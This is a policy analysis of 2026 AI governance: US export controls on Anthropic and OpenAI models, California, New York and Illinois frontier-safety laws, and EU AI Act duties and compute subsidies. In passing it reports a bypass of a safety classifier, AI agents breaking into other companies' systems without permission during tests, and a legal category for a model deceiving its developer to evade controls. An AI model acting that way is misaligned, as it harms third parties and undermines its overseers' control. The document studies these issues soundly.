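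The threat of government action may have encouraged even the earlier work. Anthropic had been discussing the planned executive order with officials for weeks, and the White House had already opposed the wider release of Mythos Preview. But the company also had a commercial reason to invest in strong safeguards. It wanted to sell a model with dangerous hacking skills to the general public and could hardly do so without them.

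Anthropic's promises of 30 June are easier to connect to the controls, although they partly continue nearly two years of joint testing. The company agreed to assign technical staff to work with government evaluators, give officials "a significant compute allocation" and let them test new safeguards as well as new models. The compute allocation reverses the usual arrangement, in which governments subsidize compute.

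Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to be generous. Bove argues that open hostility with the administration, or the risk of another shutdown, could have hindered the sale. Anthropic had sued over its exclusion from defence contracts, but it seems to have negotiated over the export controls.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day the government partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to only about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each company's participation. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI says only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that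 the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology had raised the concerns behind the request to limit the release.

OpenAI had been showing the models to officials for a month. It had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve customers one by one. It cooperated because it thought this was the fastest way to reach a broad release within weeks, but it objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default".

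OpenAI assessed the most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, as better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out complete attacks. In the company's tests, it found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a full working attack on its own.

OpenAI published one of the few figures for safety compute. It used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which is like running 80 of these older Nvidia chips for a year. At an assumed price of $1 to $2 per A100 hour, that would cost $0.7 million to $1.4 million. By late September the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The searches preceded the limited preview, so the preview did not cause them, though the treatment of Anthropic might have added some urgency.

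The limits on GPT-5.6 probably hurt OpenAI less than the directive hurt Anthropic, because OpenAI did not have to withdraw a product that people were already using. The limits also make it harder to explain the June controls as a grudge against Anthropic, since OpenAI, which was on better terms with the administration, faced restrictions two weeks later.

Race models predict that a laboratory that falls behind will become less careful. Anthropic lost the use of its best product for nearly three weeks, yet it promised more safety work. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because Anthropic had to satisfy officials about its safeguards before it could return to the race, and any advantage for OpenAI was brief.

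### Which safety work became more valuable

The controls made protection against cyber misuse much more valuable, particularly the ability to repair a safeguard quickly. Anthropic trained its new classifier within about two weeks. A laboratory without a team ready to do that would have lost sales for longer. The controls also gave laboratories more reason to test models with officials before release, although Anthropic had done some of this testing for Fable 5 and it did not prevent the directive.

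Other kinds of safety work gained much less. The classified test in the June order concerns hacking, so a laboratory gets no obvious credit for studying whether a model might deceive its users or help someone make a biological weapon. If engineers are scarce, these projects could lose staff to cybersecurity.

Officials also gave laboratories a reason to block too many requests. Suppose a model receives a million coding requests, of which 100 are malicious. A stricter classifier might stop 99 of the malicious requests instead of 95, but also block an additional 1% of the harmless ones. The laboratory would then turn away almost 10,000 legitimate requests to stop four more malicious ones. That might be worthwhile if those four could cause a disaster. But a laboratory that fears an export ban will use the stricter classifier even when they could not cause one, because officials do not penalise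 it for blocking legitimate requests.

A cautious laboratory can be worse off than a permissive one. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and made this margin unusually wide for Fable 5. Anthropic says the Amazon researchers had bypassed only this margin. Other public models found the same vulnerabilities without a bypass, because their safeguards did not block the request. If officials respond to the existence of a bypass rather than the harm it makes possible, a laboratory can reduce its risk of government restrictions by blocking less.

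### Reporting flaws and admitting limits

Outside researchers may hesitate to report flaws, since a report from Amazon led to the withdrawal of a model that Amazon itself offered to its cloud customers. Laboratories could respond by letting fewer outsiders test their models, or by demanding secrecy from the testers they allow.

Anthropic did the opposite, at least in public. It opened a programme for researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 and promised to notify the government of significant ones. This is good for safety and also benefits the company, which will more often learn of a flaw before officials do and can present them with a fix.

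Laboratories also kept disclosing problems after June. In late July, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their models had broken into other companies' systems during cybersecurity tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Meta disclosed a similar case in August. These disclosures are reassuring, but outsiders already knew about some of the incidents, so the laboratories would have had difficulty concealing them. The disclosures are therefore little evidence of whether a laboratory would report a flaw that only it had noticed.

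These break-ins seem much more serious than the bypass of Fable 5, since the models entered real companies' systems without permission. Yet there are no reports that the Commerce Department imposed new export controls in response. A laboratory would have trouble working out from these cases which flaws lead to a ban.

When it released Fable 5, Anthropic had also warned that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks was probably impossible. There is no evidence that officials used this warning against the company, but it did not protect the company either. Other laboratories have little reason to be frank about their models' weaknesses if officials may treat one of them as grounds for a recall.

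An agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks would help. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort an attack takes and how easily others could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on the first criterion. The government should probably not adopt the scale unchanged, because Anthropic proposed it after a dispute over its own model, but laboratories would learn more from almost any published scale than they did from the June directive.

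### Do case-by-case controls produce safeguards?

The government can point out that within 18 days it had a better classifier for the reported technique and a promise of earlier and deeper access to Anthropic's models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the two weeks of joint work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. On this view, officials who can stop a release get safeguards that a request alone would not produce, and they can act within days on risks that legislators did not foresee.

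Critics mostly accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic supports such a power if it comes from a transparent law based on technical facts. The company warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry, because every laboratory's safeguards have similar gaps. Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein had objected to informal control before June, in their analysis "AI Governance by Phone Call". Pompilio (2026) recommends that analysis as background to the order in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*.

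A threat prompts more safety work when that work does more to reduce the danger to the firm. Suppose a recall would cost a laboratory $400 million and additional safeguards would cost $50 million. If the safeguards cut the chance of a recall from 20% to 5%, they save an expected $60 million and are worth buying. If recalls depend so much on politics and luck that the same safeguards cut the chance only to 15%, they save an expected $20 million, less than they cost, and the laboratory would do better to spend the money on lobbying. Similarly, Tsoy finds that liability for accidents that safety work cannot prevent may lower investment in safety.

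The June cases fall between these examples. Anthropic's model was banned even though the company considered its safeguards the strongest ever deployed. OpenAI consulted officials for a month and still misjudged what they would demand. However, if Sacks is right that Anthropic refused a fix, the company could have avoided the ban without giving up much. The controls seem to have led laboratories to add safeguards, mainly by making them respond faster to officials' complaints. It is less clear that the controls gave anyone a reason to invest in safety years in advance.

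### The August framework and the September accord

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework required by the June order. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or say when companies would start using it. Officials presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others the next day.

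Most of what is publicly known comes from people briefed at those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models (those not released for download) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. Companies should submit models that are almost ready for release, and several officials share the review, which lasts up to 30 days.

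During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that keeps detailed records of who uses it, and employees have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes this limit to cover the developer's own staff. That would reduce the risks from laboratories using powerful unreleased models internally, a danger many earlier proposals had overlooked. But it could also keep safety researchers away from a model in the last month before its release, when they would want to fix whatever the government finds.

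The framework is weaker because it excludes open models. Anthropic reported that Kimi K2.7 could reproduce what Fable 5 did in June, yet the framework does not cover open models from Chinese laboratories such as Moonshot. A US developer could also avoid a month's delay by publishing its model for download, even though it could not then recall it or stop users from removing its safeguards. Nolan also reports the opposite worry, that customers will prefer closed models because they seem to have government approval.

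People who disagree about regulation objected to the framework's secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears overregulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot protect the public. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the job and has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would set up civilian-led oversight. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition from left and right was calling for the framework to be published. Large laboratories had seen the rules, but most open-source developers had not. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

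On 29 September Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an independent auditor and make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems found.

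Following the accord would require more safety investment than following the August framework, because the accord covers training as well as release and includes biological and chemical risks. But it creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it only "morally binding", and Amodei described it as "a start".

There seems to be no public record of which models the government reviewed after August, how long the reviews took or whether it demanded changes. The government also has not announced a legal process for stopping a release. According to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal circulating by mid-November, companies were still deciding for themselves which models were dangerous. The proposal would have agencies publish a scale of hazards within six months, set safeguards for each level and place independent examiners inside the laboratories. Until something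 like that exists, a laboratory planning a release has to guess from the events of June what would satisfy the Commerce Department.

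## California, New York and Illinois: safety laws beside public compute and data-centre tax relief

Federal officials have kept most of their expectations for frontier laboratories private, but three states have written theirs into laws with fixed thresholds, deadlines and fines. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Each state has also promised or provided support for AI, most of which goes to universities and data-centre operators rather than to the laboratories that the safety laws regulate.

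| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
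| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
| Main public support | CalCompute (planned) | Empire AI; some sales-tax relief | Sales-tax exemption for data centres |

### California: duties now, compute later

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the law as a way to both boost innovation and protect the public.

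The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. About 30,000 Nvidia H200 chips running at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed could do that in three months. A developer that passes both this threshold and the revenue threshold must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

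A developer with lower revenue has fewer duties but still has to report serious incidents. The clause on fines covers only large developers, so a laboratory with billions in investment and few sales could miss a reporting deadline without risking this fine.

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework but sets no minimum level of safety, so the developer has a reason not to promise too much. In February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI believed it had complied and called the framework's wording ambiguous. The dispute gives lawyers at other laboratories a reason to make their frameworks vaguer, whoever is right.

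The law also lets a laboratory weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The whistleblower rules may do more for safety teams than the fine does, because they make it riskier for a laboratory to hire a safety team and ignore what it finds. A laboratory may not punish employees who manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. If one of these employees sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the laboratory must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

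The same statute provides for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster that would preferably belong to the University of California. A 14-member consortium is supposed to report by 1 January 2027 on what the cluster would cost and who could use it. But this part of the law takes effect only when the legislature appropriates money for it. In spring 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, was still seeking that money. It is unclear whether the June 2026 budget included it, and even if it did, the consortium would have had only half a year to design the cluster.

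So far, California has mostly restricted frontier laboratories. It has long had no sales-tax exemption specifically for data centres. If the state builds CalCompute, academics could use it for safety research they can't afford today, but the statute doesn't reserve any of its compute for such work.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If nobody was hurt and the agents did not deceive OpenAI in this way, OpenAI probably had no duty to report the break-in under SB 53.

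California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated anyway and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and of obstructing the state's investigations. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

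It is unclear whether the case involves SB 53. The statute leaves a developer's duties under other laws intact, so its $1 million limit doesn't cap what OpenAI could lose. A win for Bonta could therefore give laboratories a stronger reason to pay for secure test environments than SB 53 does.

### New York: different recipients, different duties

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. It also replaced the compute-based threshold for large developers with California's revenue threshold.

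In other ways New York is stricter than California. A laboratory must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, notes that a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules, so New York could tighten some requirements without passing another law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that large developers will pay for this oversight through assessments.

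New York's largest AI subsidy goes to academic research. Governor Hochul launched Empire AI in 2024 as a computing centre at the University at Buffalo for a consortium of universities and research institutes. It began with $400 million, of which the state promised up to $275 million, and later commitments took the total above $500 million. The RAISE Act exempts academic research, according to MultiState, so the researchers who use Empire AI have no duties under the Act. The laboratories it covers can't use the cluster for their commercial models, although they may benefit from the published research and hire people who trained there.

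New York's computing cluster and its safety law are aimed at two separate groups, so there is little conflict between the two policies. But the subsidy also does little to help a laboratory pay for safety work, and if anything the laboratories are paying the state.

New York's tax relief for data centres is older. Since 2000 the state has charged no sales tax on equipment for data centres that sell web hosting, a category that does not clearly include clusters that train AI models. Local development agencies can also waive sales tax for individual projects. At the state's 4% rate, exempting $1 billion of equipment saves the buyer $40 million, before counting local taxes.

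### Illinois: an outside auditor and a tax exemption

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law's main addition is an independent audit requirement. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that this requirement starts a year after the rest of the law, which gives developers time to prepare.

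Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a compliance audit. An auditor might discover that a laboratory skipped a test it had promised to run, which outsiders would otherwise learn only from a whistleblower or a leak. But a laboratory with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The laboratory also chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has the same problem, which regulators have spent decades trying to contain.

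Illinois also offers data-centre operators much more tax relief than New York does. Since 2019, qualifying data centres have been able to buy equipment free of sales tax for up to 20 years. To qualify, an operator must invest at least $250 million, create at least 20 jobs and meet an environmental standard. In February 2026 Pritzker proposed pausing approvals of new projects for two years, so later data centres may not qualify.

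The exemption is conditional funding, but its conditions concern jobs and buildings. A data centre gets the same relief whether its tenants train a frontier model with excellent safeguards, train one with no safeguards, or do not train models at all.

### What $1 billion of equipment saves

Illinois's general sales-tax rate is 6.25%, so a data-centre operator that buys $1 billion of exempt equipment saves $62.5 million, and more where local taxes apply. It can save again each time it replaces its chips, which it will probably do several times in 20 years. By comparison, the maximum fine for a first violation of SB 315 is $1 million.

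This comparison shows how much money the state puts behind each policy, but it isn't evidence that the exemption encourages a laboratory to break the safety law.

Suppose the operator is a cloud company that passes $25 million of its tax saving on to a laboratory through lower rent. Suppose also that following SB 315 costs the laboratory $3 million a year, and ignoring it carries a 50% chance of a $1 million fine. The expected fine is $0.5 million, so the laboratory comes out $2.5 million ahead by ignoring the law. The fine is too small to make compliance worthwhile in this example, and abolishing the tax exemption wouldn't change that, because the laboratory gets the lower rent whether or not it complies.

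The result would change if Illinois made the exemption depend on compliance. With the same 50% chance of detection, the operator would expect to lose $31 million if its tenant ignored the law, so it would probably write the safety duties into the lease. Losing the exemption would be a far stronger penalty than the fine, but the condition would be hard to administer because a cloud company may have hundreds of tenants and may not know what they are training. More than 30 states exempt data-centre equipment, so an operator that disliked the condition could also build elsewhere, such as in Indiana.

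A $1 million fine is only 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. It is also about what OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 would cost at market prices, so avoiding the fine would hardly justify one such search on its own. Even a small fine can matter, though, if a laboratory cares about its reputation or expects investors to react to a violation.

### Lobbying, frameworks and location

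AI laboratories have been friendlier to these laws than the wider technology industry has. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements, and SB 53 includes a narrow version of this idea that lets state officials accept an equivalent federal system for reporting incidents. In Illinois, OpenAI backed SB 315 while industry trade groups opposed it, according to *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* (da Costa).

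Other spending opposed state regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI safeguards.

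The prediction that firms resist a measure in proportion to the profits at stake explains some of this. The laboratories could readily support SB 53 because it required little beyond what they were already doing. According to the statute, the major developers had voluntarily made publishing frameworks an industry practice. A laboratory that already publishes a framework may also support the law to bind competitors that don't. Brockman's donation is harder to explain this way, since the company he leads has endorsed one of the laws. He may prefer a single federal standard.

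For the same reason, published frameworks are poor evidence that the laws increased safety investment. Anthropic published a framework specifically for SB 53 in December 2025, but it has had a safety policy since 2023. It would be more useful to compare it with a laboratory that had no framework until the law required one.

There is no clear case of a frontier laboratory moving because of these laws. Moving would not help much, because SB 53's definition of a frontier developer does not depend on where the company trains its models. A laboratory could train in Texas, keep its headquarters in Nevada and still have duties under California law.

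Data centres are more mobile, but the largest went elsewhere before these laws existed. Construction of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and xAI's in Memphis, Tennessee, began in 2024, more than a year before Newsom signed SB 53. Cheap land and quick access to electricity explain those locations better than safety laws do. Tax relief could still affect the choice between two otherwise similar sites. A state's exemption therefore mostly affects where a company builds, while its safety law mostly affects what the company publishes, so the two policies don't push the same decision in opposite directions.

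### The federal campaign against state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to discourage state AI laws through lawsuits and the loss of federal money. Supporters argue that conflicting state rules slow American companies. House members warned in a letter to the Commerce Department, published by the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, that a patchwork of state rules could make the United States lose its lead over China. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) reports that Evans and Rep. Nick Langworthy asked the department to put the RAISE Act on its list of burdensome laws.

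The patchwork argument is fairly weak against these three laws. A laboratory that reports every incident within 72 hours usually meets California's 15-day deadline too, and it can write one framework for all three states. The argument is stronger against laws that differ in kind, such as Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, the only state law the order names.

An executive order can't cancel a state law. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) notes that the laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress intervenes. Trump therefore ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them in court, and the department formed it on 9 January 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) lists the grounds for a challenge: the law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, existing federal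 law overrides it, or the attorney general considers it unlawful for some other reason.

The commerce argument relies on a doctrine that stops states from discriminating against interstate trade or burdening it excessively. This argument would be difficult to win, because SB 53 treats Californian and outside developers alike, and in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a Californian rule on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states.

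A more basic problem with the claim that federal law already overrides the state laws is that Congress has passed no law on frontier safety. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to do this. The FTC's theory also seems a poor fit for SB 53 and the laws modelled on it, which mainly require companies to publish and report information.

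A free-speech challenge might be stronger. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderate content. A developer could object to mandatory safety frameworks on similar grounds.

Lawsuits may have had some effect even without a ruling. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law, and in May the state replaced it with a milder one based on notices. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. But Colorado had already delayed the original law, so its legislators had doubts before the lawsuits. Illinois passed the strictest of the three frontier laws seven months after Trump's order.

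### Broadband money as a penalty

The order threatens states' funding from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose their non-deployment funds, the money left over after they pay to build networks. *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) put the amount remaining in the programme at $21 billion.

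Congress can attach conditions to grants if they are clear and related to the purpose of the spending. Trump's order connects broadband funding to state AI rules by arguing that fragmented rules threaten AI applications that need fast networks. Critics can reply that this connection is weak and that Congress never agreed to the condition. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from a budget bill that would have tied broadband money to a pause on state AI regulation. A president who imposes a similar condition without Congress is in a weak legal position.

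This penalty is also oddly targeted. A state would lose broadband money because of a law that binds a handful of AI companies. People who need better internet access or training would bear the loss, while the companies would lose nothing and might gain if the state gave in.

The Commerce Department was supposed to publish its list of onerous laws and the funding condition by 11 March 2026. It had published neither by June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. At a hearing on 30 June, the head of the agency that runs BEAD promised guidance on the delayed money "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). In early September the agency directed some of the money to a new round of construction bids but postponed guidance on other uses. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that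 states were still waiting for that guidance at the end of the month, and that senators from both parties had asked for it.

California has since accepted $1.4 billion from BEAD to build networks. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) describes a dispute over the state's net neutrality law and other telecom rules. The payment is not evidence that Washington had accepted SB 53.

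By the end of November, the campaign had produced no federal statute overriding state AI laws and apparently no court ruling against any of those laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) expected the question to move to Congress in January, when Democrats take control of the House. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. On 19 November Trahan proposed a different approach, under which federal law would override only weaker state laws.

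The wording matters most for Illinois's audits, because it isn't clear whether a duty enacted in 2026 but starting in 2028 would count as new. A laboratory that begins preparing in early 2027 might pay for an audit that Congress then forbids Illinois to require. Publishing a framework is a safer investment, because California already requires one and any federal replacement would probably include a similar requirement.

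## European Union: AI Act duties, public computing centres and delayed rules

The European Union can fine a large laboratory hundreds of times more than California, New York or Illinois can, and it can order a model off the market. These powers come from the AI Act, a 2024 law that covers AI applications and the general-purpose models behind them. The EU and its member states also plan to spend up to €10 billion on computing time at new data centres, partly so that European companies can build frontier models. In June 2026, after pressure from industry, the EU postponed some of the Act's duties, but not those for frontier laboratories.

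### Duties for general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2025, a company that releases a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to document how it built and tested the model and give technical information to businesses that build on it. It must also have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of free and open models don't have to provide the documentation or technical information unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

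The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The 30,000 chips that would need three months to reach California's threshold would pass the European one in nine days. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model is less dangerous than the Act presumes, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

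Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking their safeguards, and must reduce any systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Its safety chapter covers biological and other mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. A company that signs must decide in advance how much of each risk it will accept, test its model against those limits, and send the Commission's AI Office a report around the time of release. If the risk is too high, the company must not go ahead. The code therefore requires companies to meet a level of safety rather than do a set amount of safety work, but each company chooses its own level, as it does under SB 53.

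The code covers a broader range of incidents than SB 53. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, which seems to include break-ins like the one at Hugging Face.

Signing the code gives a company limited legal protection. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes that a company is presumed to comply only if it follows a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard recognised in EU law. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

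The Commission's powers to inspect and recall models took effect on 2 August 2026, along with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

For a laboratory with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million. Even a 5% chance of that fine is an expected loss of €30 million, about 20 times the cost of OpenAI's automated jailbreak searches on GPT-5.6. The fine is therefore large enough to change a safety budget if laboratories believe the Commission would impose it. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so laboratories have little experience from which to judge whether it would.

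### Public money, committed and hoped for

The EU already runs AI factories, which are public supercomputers with support staff for researchers and companies. It has 19 in 16 countries, built with €2.6 billion, according to *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a presentation by EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing body.

The planned gigafactories would be much larger. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) call for up to seven, each with computing power equal to at least 75,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The strongest AI factory, JUPITER in Germany, has the equivalent of about 24,000. Even the first phase of a large gigafactory, with the equivalent of 40,000 H100s, could train a model past the systemic-risk threshold in about a week if used for nothing else. The EU is therefore helping to pay for computers that could train the models it regulates most strictly.

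Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI in February 2025, with a headline figure of €200 billion. Private investors had pledged €150 billion of this through a business group, the EU AI Champions Initiative, and the remaining €50 billion was to come from public sources. The European Commission said that €20 billion "will be mobilised" for gigafactories, but "mobilised" funds can include private money.

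| Money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI factories | €2.6 billion | Existing programme |
| Gigafactories, first phase, from the EU | €1 billion | Secured in the current budget |
| Gigafactories, first phase, from member states | At least €1 billion | Some states still completing budget procedures |
| Gigafactories, expansion, from the EU | Up to €4 billion | Depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028 |
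| Gigafactories, expansion, from member states | At least as much as the EU | Depends on the EU's share |
| Gigafactories, from private investors | About €20 billion | Hoped for |

*Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) puts the programme's size at about €30 billion, so the EU has firmly committed only about 3% of the total. Even the first national contributions are taking longer than planned. In November, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for the four medium-sized sites to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures. Bidding for the three largest sites closed on 3 December.

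The EU and member states promise to buy computing time for five years once a gigafactory is running, rather than paying for construction directly. The EU's share may not exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. The private owners must raise the construction money themselves, but they can show lenders that they have a guaranteed customer.

A large site receives €400 million of public money in the first phase. At an assumed price of €2 per chip-hour, this would buy about 11% of the site's capacity over five years. The owners would have to sell the rest, and Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) warns that the most likely large buyers include the American cloud companies that Europe wants to depend on less. The tender allows sales to these companies. If the new sites make computing cheaper, some of the benefit may reach American laboratories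 that rent from them.

### Does access depend on safety practice?

A gigafactory must comply with the AI Act, and its owners can win points in the award scoring for offering customers safety filters and auditing tools. These tools share 25 points with other services, such as ready-made models, while the number of chips can earn up to 50 in the same part of the scoring. The award criteria do not score the safety records of the laboratories that will train models there, and a laboratory could rent the chips without using the auditing tools.

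The tender is much stricter about who can be a customer. The owners must screen all users, including those who come through a cloud company, and a public oversight board must approve foreign customers that might threaten the EU's interests. According to the June presentation, sites with American chips would also have to comply with American restrictions on how those chips are used. A customer can therefore be refused access because of its nationality or security risk, but the tender does not require it to have tested its model for dangerous abilities.

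Small companies can get access to an AI factory even more easily. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* offers entry-level users access within two working days, on a first-come, first-served basis. That leaves little time to review applicants' safety practices, but a review would probably not be worth the effort for a start-up trying out a small model. The case for a review is stronger when a developer wants thousands of chips for months.

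The EU could fairly easily require any customer that trains a systemic-risk model on publicly purchased computing time to submit its safety report before the run begins, and stop access if the AI Office finds serious gaps. This would give the Commission a quicker response than a fine. But a laboratory with plenty of private compute could use that instead, so the requirement would mostly affect European developers that are behind the leaders.

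### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act. It wanted the duties for high-risk systems to begin when technical standards were ready, or on a set final date at the latest. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Parliament adopted the amendments in June 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the member states' final approval on 29 June.

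| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National sandboxes, where companies can try out AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
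| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

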